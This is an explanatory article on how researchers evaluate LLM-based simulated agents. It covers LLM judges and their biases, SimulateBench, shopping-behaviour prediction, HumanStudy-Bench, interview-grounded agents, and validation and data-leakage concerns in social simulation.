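| Conscientiousness | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Extraversion | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Agreeableness | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Neuroticism | 0.22 | 0.42 |

With 16 ratings, a rank correlation must reach about 0.50 to be statistically significant, so only the results for extraversion and agreeableness are clearly above zero. The differences between scores are stronger evidence for the observers. Their agreeableness ratings differed from the human ones by 0.47 points on average, compared with 1.19 for self-reports, and they were also closer on the other four traits.

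The correlations improved with more observers but levelled off at about five to seven. Huang and Hadfi compare this to the wisdom of crowds. However, all 15 observers were the same model with different names, ages and relationships to the agent, so they are much less informative than 15 people would be. Averaging their ratings removes the quirks of particular conversations, but it would not remove a bias they all share, such as a tendency of GPT-4o to see politeness as warmth.

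Simulated observers would also make it practical to have separate groups rate Benjamin on day 1 and day 7, which could otherwise take hundreds of human raters.

### Examining an agent on its own profile

A cheaper alternative uses no judge. Xiao, Cheng and colleagues (2023) introduced SimulateBench in *How Far Are LLMs from Believable AI?* It contains 8,400 multiple-choice questions about 65 characters from television series such as *The Simpsons* and *Breaking Bad*. A model receives a long profile of a character, plays that character and answers questions about the character's life. Its consistency score is the share of correct answers.

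For robustness, the researchers changed a detail of the profile, such as the year of birth, adjusted the questions to match and repeated the test. The standard deviation σ of the resulting scores, divided by their mean μ, shows how much such details matter:

RCoV = σ / μ

GPT-4 scored 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75 when Homer Simpson's birth year was set to 1956, 1985 and 2000. The standard deviation is about 0.008 and the mean is 0.76. Dividing the first by the second gives an RCoV of about 0.01, where lower is better. Models that are consistently wrong can also get a good RCoV. Vicuna-7B had an excellent 0.006 on the age test but got more than half of its answers wrong.

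When the profile contained the answer, GPT-4 was right in 97 to 100 percent of cases. When it didn't, the correct choice was that there wasn't enough information, but GPT-4 chose this for only 6 percent of such questions about relationships. Xiao and colleagues call these invented answers "simulation hallucination". In their example, GPT-3.5 answered as Homer Simpson that he is a Christian, which wasn't in the profile. But the Simpsons go to church regularly, so most viewers would find this answer more convincing than saying there wasn't enough information.

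SimulateBench measures fidelity to a text. The researchers didn't ask observers whether the characters were believable, so there are no human scores to compare it with. It could still be useful for checking that an agent's software has incorporated the latest version of its description, before anyone tests whether people notice the difference.

### Circular evaluations

An evaluation is circular when the thing being tested also supplies the standard. In *SOTOPIA*, GPT-4 wrote the characters, their relationships and the scenarios, all of which the researchers checked, removing a tenth of the scenarios. GPT-4 also played some of the characters and scored the results, and it received the highest average score for believability. The crowdworkers' ratings showed a similar trend, so the ranking of the models was probably about right. Without those ratings, the researchers could not have told whether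 GPT-4 scored highest because it was the most believable or because its scoring was biased toward its own output.

The danger is greatest if a judge prefers text written in its own style. GPT-4's characters used 45.5 words per turn in the harder scenarios, while people used 16.8. A judge that rates long, considerate replies as natural would favour the model over the people. *PersonaEval* lists preference for a judge's own model family among the known problems but doesn't measure it.

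Using a different model as the judge helps, as Ryu and colleagues did with agents based on Gemma. It isn't a complete solution, because developers train many models on similar text and for similar standards of helpfulness. Researchers can measure at least the difference between two judges by having each score agents from both families:

difference in preference = (A's score for A − A's score for B) − (B's score for A − B's score for B)

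Suppose judge A gives A's agents 8.5 and B's agents 7.5, while judge B gives both 8.0. The result is 1.0, so at least one judge is favouring its own family or marking down the other. It could be either judge, and only outside evidence, such as human ratings of the same agents, can show which.

Evaluations of systems like *Evolving Agents* can also become circular when an LLM judge reads the agent's written account of its own growth and repeats it as a finding. Removing such passages before the evaluation is even more important than with human readers, since the judge may well be the same model that wrote them.

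### Agreeing with people who are wrong

An automated judge that agrees closely with human observers can repeat their mistakes. In Jones and Bergen's games with GPT-4.5 and a persona, interrogators mistook the model for the person 73 percent of the time, so a judge that always identified the person correctly would agree with them in only 27 percent of games.

Developers have to decide what an automated judge should predict. If the goal is for agents to seem believable, as in a game, the judge can reasonably copy players' verdicts, including their mistakes. If the goal is for agents to resemble real people, developers should test the judge on questions with a known answer, such as which of two records came from a person. Agreement with observers then matters only where the observers are accurate. Reporting "human-level agreement" for a judge trained on lay ratings can hide this choice, because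 readers may take agreement to mean accuracy.

### The case for using them anyway

LLM judges are much cheaper and faster than human ones. Huang and Hadfi spent about $2.90 per agent, which covered 75 conversations and all the questionnaires. They paid each human participant £2.25 to read five conversations, so 15 human observers would have cost nearly £34 per agent, not including the cost of generating the conversations. In Ryu and colleagues' test, the LLM judge assessed all 32 criteria in about 21 minutes, compared with an hour of a designer's full attention, and it can repeat the assessment after every change to the software.

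The scale at which an LLM judge can work matters even more than its price. It could read whole weeks of activity from every agent in a simulation, and do the same for dozens of repeated simulations. Even a mediocre judge could then show how much the results vary between runs, which 30 careful people evaluating a single run can't.

An automated judge with a fixed model version and fixed instructions is easier to rerun than a panel of people. But it can repeat the same wrong verdict, and the order of the records or the wording of the instructions can still affect its scores. Researchers should vary both and report how much the scores change.

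The best use of human observers may be to rate a random sample of logs so that an LLM judge's scores can be corrected. Suppose the judge rates 500 logs from the full system and 500 from an ablated version, with averages of 8.9 and 8.6. People then rate 40 random logs from each, and the judge's scores on those logs average 1.4 points higher than theirs for the full system and 0.8 higher for the ablated version. Subtracting these errors gives 7.5 and 7.8, which reverses the order. If the judge's error varies by 1.5 points from log to log, the corrected difference has a standard error of about 0.34, so the reversal could easily be chance. With 200 human ratings per version, the standard error would fall to 0.15, and a difference of 0.3 would be two standard errors, which is some evidence of a real difference.

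## Checking agents against records of real people

Human ratings can correct an LLM judge, but the result is still an impression, and log metrics only compare an agent with itself or another version. Researchers can also put an agent in a situation that real people have faced and compare its behaviour with theirs. BFI-Adapt used human data in this way for personality scores, but records of behaviour allow a more direct test.

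### Predicting a shopper's next action

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, distinguish between how human an agent seems and how accurately it reproduces what a person does. To measure accuracy, they used records of 31,865 shopping sessions, containing 230,965 actions, from 3,526 Amazon customers who had agreed to data collection. Each session starts with a search and ends with either a purchase (4,432 sessions) or the shopper closing the browser window (27,433 sessions).

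At each step, the model receives the text and structure of the current page, the earlier pages and everything the shopper has done so far. The records don't show why people acted as they did, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a plausible reason for every action, and the reasons for past actions are included in the model's input. The model then generates a reason for the next action, followed by the action, which can be a click, a typed entry or the end of the session. Before the following step, the software replaces the model's choice with the shopper's actual action, so one mistake doesn't lead to others, as it could for an agent running by itself.

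A prediction counts as correct only if the kind of action, its target and any typed text all match exactly. If the shopper searches for "disney gift card" and the model predicts a search for "disney gift cards", the prediction is wrong. Lu and colleagues calculated the accuracy for each session and then averaged over sessions, so that long sessions don't count more than short ones. They also tested whether the model could predict from the history how the session would end. The F1 score for this task is high only if the model finds most of the real purchases without predicting many false ones.

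| Model | Exact next action | Purchase or exit (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 11.86% | 20.01% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, prompted | 11.69% | 18.54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 4.25% | 11.94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on actions | 16.67% | 26.92% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on actions and reasons | 17.26% | 33.86% |

DeepSeek-R1 had the best result of the models given only a prompt, at 11.86 percent. A much smaller model did better after fine-tuning, or further training, on other shopping sessions.

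The study has no simple baseline for these scores, but its totals give a rough one. The test skips the first action of each session, which leaves 199,100 actions, and in about 14 percent of them the shopper closes the browser. If the test sessions resemble the whole dataset, a program that always closed the browser would score around 14 percent, higher than any of the prompted models. A program that always predicted a purchase would get an F1 of about 24 percent, also higher than theirs. Neither program would be useful as a simulated shopper, so an accuracy score should come with a check on whether the agent's overall mix of actions looks human.

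The prompted models failed this check too. People searched 2.82 times per session on average, over seven times as often as they used a filter. The models tended to keep their first search term, filter too much and buy too often. Lu and colleagues suspect this comes from training and testing models on finishing tasks, whereas real shoppers mostly leave without buying anything. Fine-tuning brought the models' mix of actions much closer to people's. After one shopper searched for "tee conector", the fine-tuned Qwen corrected the spelling and searched again, as the shopper did, while Claude clicked on a product in the results.

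Fine-tuning also helped on a second dataset, which has 692 sessions from 51 people, raising Qwen2.5-7B's score from 4.10 to 35.14 percent. The best prompted model, GPT-4.1, scored 21.28 percent. Scores depend a lot on the dataset. All the prompted models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

### Why a believable agent can predict badly

An observer judges whether a person could plausibly act as the agent did, while the accuracy score measures whether the agent did what one particular person did. Suppose a search returns 20 similar phone cases and shoppers pick each equally often. A click on any of the 20 is believable, but no model could predict the real click more than 5 percent of the time.

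The models in the shopping study were also at a disadvantage because they weren't given product photos, the page layout, or any information about the shopper beyond the current session. In addition, people make typos and half-random clicks that they might not repeat. Lu and colleagues didn't measure how often a shopper would make the same choice twice, so nobody knows how far 11.86 percent is from the best possible score.

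Not all of the gap comes from strict scoring, though. Buying a well-reviewed product after a single search is reasonable, so someone reading that log would find nothing wrong. The problem becomes obvious only across a thousand logs, when far more agents buy something than people do. The observers in *Evolving Agents* each read a handful of records, too few to notice this kind of error.

Scores can also be less strict than an exact match. *mini-psych-agent* (2026) trains a small neural network on people's behaviour in a psychological task, then uses it to assess how human-like an agent's behaviour is in the same task. Such a model can give credit for an action that many people take, even if a particular participant did something else. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) pairs real customers with agents built to resemble them and separately compares their purchases, their conversations with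 a shopping assistant and their ratings of it. This makes it easier to detect an agent that buys the right thing for the wrong reasons or after a very different conversation.

### Rebuilding published experiments

Psychologists have published thousands of experiments with known results, and researchers can rerun them with agents as participants. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) presents HumanStudy-Bench, a platform for doing this. The team chose 12 studies from about 100 candidates, on topics such as bargaining, trust and first impressions. They extracted the instructions, conditions and statistical tests from each paper and turned them into a program that gives agents the same tasks in text form. The benchmark scores 45 hypotheses. Later research had confirmed the same or nearly the same effect for 21 of them,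 and only the broader phenomenon for the other 24.

The platform runs the original statistical tests on the agents' answers and compares the results with the published ones in two ways. The Probability Alignment Score (PAS) measures whether people and agents lead to the same conclusion. It converts each result into the probabilities that the effect is positive, negative or absent, then multiplies the matching probabilities and adds them up:

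PAS = h₊a₊ + h₋a₋ + h₀a₀

Here h stands for humans and a for agents. Suppose the human data give 0.95 for a positive effect, 0.01 for a negative one and 0.04 for none, and the agents' data give 0.20, 0.05 and 0.75. The PAS is 0.19 + 0.0005 + 0.03, or about 0.22.

The Effect Consistency Score (ECS) compares the sizes of the effects:

ECS = 1 − MSE / V

MSE is the average squared difference between the agents' effects and the human ones, and V is the MSE expected if the two sets were uncorrelated. A perfect match scores 1, and a simulation whose effect sizes are unrelated to the human ones scores 0.

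Liu and colleagues tested ten models in four versions: with no description, with an instruction to act as a human participant, with demographic details added, and with a life story as well. GPT-5 Nano had the best score on both measures, with a PAS of 0.589 when given life stories and an ECS of 0.292 when given only the instruction to act as a participant. Liu and colleagues also simulated repeating the studies with the original number of people, treating the published effects as true. These simulated repeats averaged 0.848 on PAS and 0.972 on ECS, so sampling noise explains little of the models' shortfall.

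In half of the comparisons where people showed a clear effect, the agents showed none or the opposite. When the agents' effect went in the right direction and the human effect wasn't tiny, the agents' effect was less than half or more than twice the size of the human one 54 percent of the time, and it was more often too large than too small. In one study, students rated how comfortable they were with drinking on campus and how comfortable they thought the average student was. People rated the average student 1.71 points higher than themselves, but the typical gap for agents was 0.63. In another, participants judged whether a company chairman had intentionally caused a side effect. Among people, 82 percent said yes if the effect was harmful and 23 percent if it was helpful. Agents showed the same pattern more strongly, with typical figures of 95.7 percent and zero.

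The conclusions about direction are more reliable than those about size, because the benchmark uses the original papers' effects as its standard and some of these look inflated. The original framing study, which tested whether people choose differently when the same options are described as gains or as losses, found an effect of 1.05. Two later meta-analyses put it at 0.31 and 0.52, although another experiment found 0.97. A simulation that matched the lowest estimate would count as badly understating the effect. Most of the ten models were small or inexpensive, so the results may not hold for the strongest ones.

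Comparing the four versions helps test whether describing agents in more detail improves them. Telling a model to act as a human participant improved agreement on 15 hypotheses and reduced it on 15. Adding demographic details raised the average PAS by 0.034, but that gain could depend on which studies the benchmark includes. Adding life stories improved agreement on 15 hypotheses and reduced it on 11, with almost no change on average.

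### Agents built from interviews

Comparing an agent with one real person requires knowing how consistent that person is. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) measured this directly in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. Their software gives a language model information about a real person and prompts it to answer questions as that person would. The team includes several of the researchers behind *Generative Agents*, but these newer agents don't live in a town or plan their days. The latest version of the paper uses Claude Opus 5.5.

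An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on social issues. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, completed the BFI-44 personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The table shows how often different predictions matched their first set of answers to 150 survey questions.

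| Basis of the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| The person's answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

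The researchers removed survey questions that closely resembled interview questions, so the model usually had to infer the answers from what people had said about their lives. Even with only a random fifth of the interview, the model scored 67.1 percent.

A one-paragraph description of a person predicted that person's answers no better than giving everyone the most common answer. This is the most worrying result for simulated towns, where agents usually start from a text of about that length. A short description can be enough to create a consistent and appealing character but still contain very little of what distinguishes one real person from another.

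It is easy to overstate how close the other agents came. An earlier version of the study reported 85 percent accuracy, which, as *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains, was a share of people's own consistency and not the raw rate of agreement. By the same calculation, the interview agents now reach 69.4 / 79.5, or 87 percent. But the most common answer reaches 75 percent without any information about the individual. A more useful figure is how much of the distance between the two benchmarks an agent covers:

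(69.4 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 0.50

The interview closes half the gap, and the interview combined with other survey answers closes two thirds. A model can also predict people's answers more accurately than people repeat them. Someone who answers yes to a question 90 percent of the time will give the same answer both times in 0.9² + 0.1², or 82 percent, of repeats, but a model that always predicts yes will be right 90 percent of the time.

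The best agents missed people's personality trait scores by an average of 0.47 points on the 1-to-5 scale. Using only demographic details gave an error of 0.65, the same as assigning everyone the average score. People's own scores differed by 0.30 between the two sessions. The scores of Wang and colleagues' personas changed by less than that after a major life event, so a change as small as theirs would be hard to detect in any one person.

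The two-hour interviews evidently helped the model a lot in predicting what people would say, but not how they would act when money was at stake. In the economic games, where participants chose how much money to keep, share or entrust to someone else, agents with the interview and survey answers had an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agents with only demographic details had an error of 0.27, and predicting the average choice for everyone gave 0.28. People differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. The agents' choices were too close to those of someone who just wants to earn as much as possible.

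Agents can also match individuals fairly well and still form an unrealistic group. The spread of the agents' survey answers was only 70 percent of the human spread when they had demographic details alone, and 87 percent when they had richer information. Researchers often miss this kind of error. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) reviewed 21 simulation studies and found that most compared averages with human data, while fewer compared the spread. Those that did usually found the agents too similar. Agents in the five experiments also exaggerated the effects, by a median factor of 8.2 with demographic details and 4.9 with the richest information, so a researcher who used them to plan a study would recruit far too few people.

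Several members of the team have founded or own shares in companies that simulate people, though the study's design and first analyses came before those companies. The latest version reports the agents' failures in detail.

### Accurate enough for what?

Researchers modelling crowds, markets and epidemics faced the same problem long before language models. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) takes its standard from that older work. A simulation has operational validity if its output is accurate enough for its intended purpose, within the range of situations it is meant to cover. It doesn't have to be realistic in every respect. A simulated town might be good enough for testing how rumours spread but useless for predicting which shop will close.

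Larooij and Törnberg turn this into three requirements. The evidence must concern the outcome or mechanism the simulation is supposed to inform, it must include human data or experimental benchmarks fixed in advance, and the results must hold over several runs. They applied these requirements to 35 papers on simulations in which LLM-driven agents interact. Fifteen papers relied only on subjective assessment, and 22 used it as their main method. At best, people judged whether the simulation looked believable; at worst, a language model judged its own output. Such judgements give a simulation face validity, meaning that it looks right to whoever inspects it. Larooij and Törnberg accept this as a first check but not as evidence of operational validity.

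Researchers verify a simulation by checking that it works as designed, for example by changing a setting and confirming that the agents respond sensibly and consistently. They validate it by comparing it with the real world. Even if every agent perfectly follows its profile, the simulation may still misrepresent how people with such profiles behave. By this distinction, the questionnaire scores in *Evolving Agents* mostly serve to verify that the nightly rewriting works.

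Most of the 35 papers reported a single run. Cost is one reason, but it doesn't excuse every case. Larooij and Törnberg calculate that a run of 100 agents with ten interactions in each of 100 steps would have cost about $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model in June 2025. Ten runs would have cost about $50 with that model and $1,000 with the more capable GPT-4.1.

The counts of 15 and 22 are approximate because one person classified all the papers. The review calls this a minor limitation on the grounds that the categories need little interpretation, but some of them do need it. For example, the review generally treats comparisons with well-known social patterns as subjective, although some of those papers measured the pattern statistically. The search dates from March 2025 and left out studies in which agents don't interact, such as the one based on interviews.

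In *Time to Close The Validation Gap in LLM Social Simulations*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Puelma Touzel, Sarangi and colleagues (2026) want the field to slow its expansion and agree on shared benchmarks, open data and reproducible methods. They worry that policymakers and epidemiologists will start using unvalidated simulators. Common benchmarks would make results easier to compare, but a simulation could do well on all of them and still be inaccurate for its own purpose.

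### Experiments the models may have read about

Larooij and Törnberg warn that behaviour which seems to emerge from interactions between simulated agents could instead reproduce a finding from the scientific literature in the model's training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), which defends one such simulation, calls this an important problem but denies that it explains the simulation's main results.

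Researchers can test whether a model is repeating a familiar result by changing the experiment. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, included versions of well-known games with payoffs changed so that the familiar result should no longer be expected, and also compared agents with people over whole games. In a public goods game, where players decide how much to pay into a shared fund, the first payments were close to human ones for eight of eleven models, but by the end no model matched what people paid. This matters for simulated towns because their agents are supposed to develop over many steps.

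*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found that some classic psychological effects appeared in agents only when the prompt named the experiment. In those cases, the agents were probably recalling the experiment's result. In the same tests, a single sentence of persona description could weaken, remove or reverse an effect.

*LLM Social-Simulation Agents in the Wild Cannot Serve as Social Scientific Evidence*, a position paper, cites research in which GPT-4's simulated results correlated strongly with human results. The correlation was also strong for experiments published after the model's training data ended, so memorization can't explain all of it. The paper argues that good predictions still don't make simulated people a substitute for real ones, because a model can predict an outcome without reproducing the process behind it.

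The studies in HumanStudy-Bench are famous, so the models' training data almost certainly covers them. Reproducing their results is therefore weaker evidence that a model can simulate people, and failing to reproduce them is stronger evidence that it can't. Unpublished clicks and survey answers are better test material, but only until they enter training data. Lu and colleagues have released their dataset, so future models may be trained on it.

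### Characters with no real counterpart

Benjamin doesn't exist, so no record can show what he would have done on Wednesday, and the real person's record in *Evolving Agents* belonged to someone else. Researchers could instead interview twenty real students, build an agent from each interview and have the students keep diaries for a week. If an agent's week resembled its own student's diary more than it resembled the other nineteen diaries, the agent would have captured something specific to that student. The students and agents would need to share some events, such as an exam or a party invitation, because otherwise their weeks would differ for reasons unrelated to character.

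An invented character has no real counterpart, so researchers can compare groups instead. They could measure how often real shy students accept invitations, how much their weeks vary and how quickly their habits change after they start university, then check whether a large number of simulated shy students show similar figures. This wouldn't prove that any one simulated student is realistic, but it could reveal that the agents as a group become outgoing far too fast.

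Lu and colleagues think agents may already be good enough for usability testing or for simulating website traffic, where individual clicks matter little. They advise against using them for A/B tests, which compare two versions of a page, because small errors in how often agents click or buy could make the wrong version look better. The agents tend to buy too much, which could ruin such a test even if every purchase looked believable.
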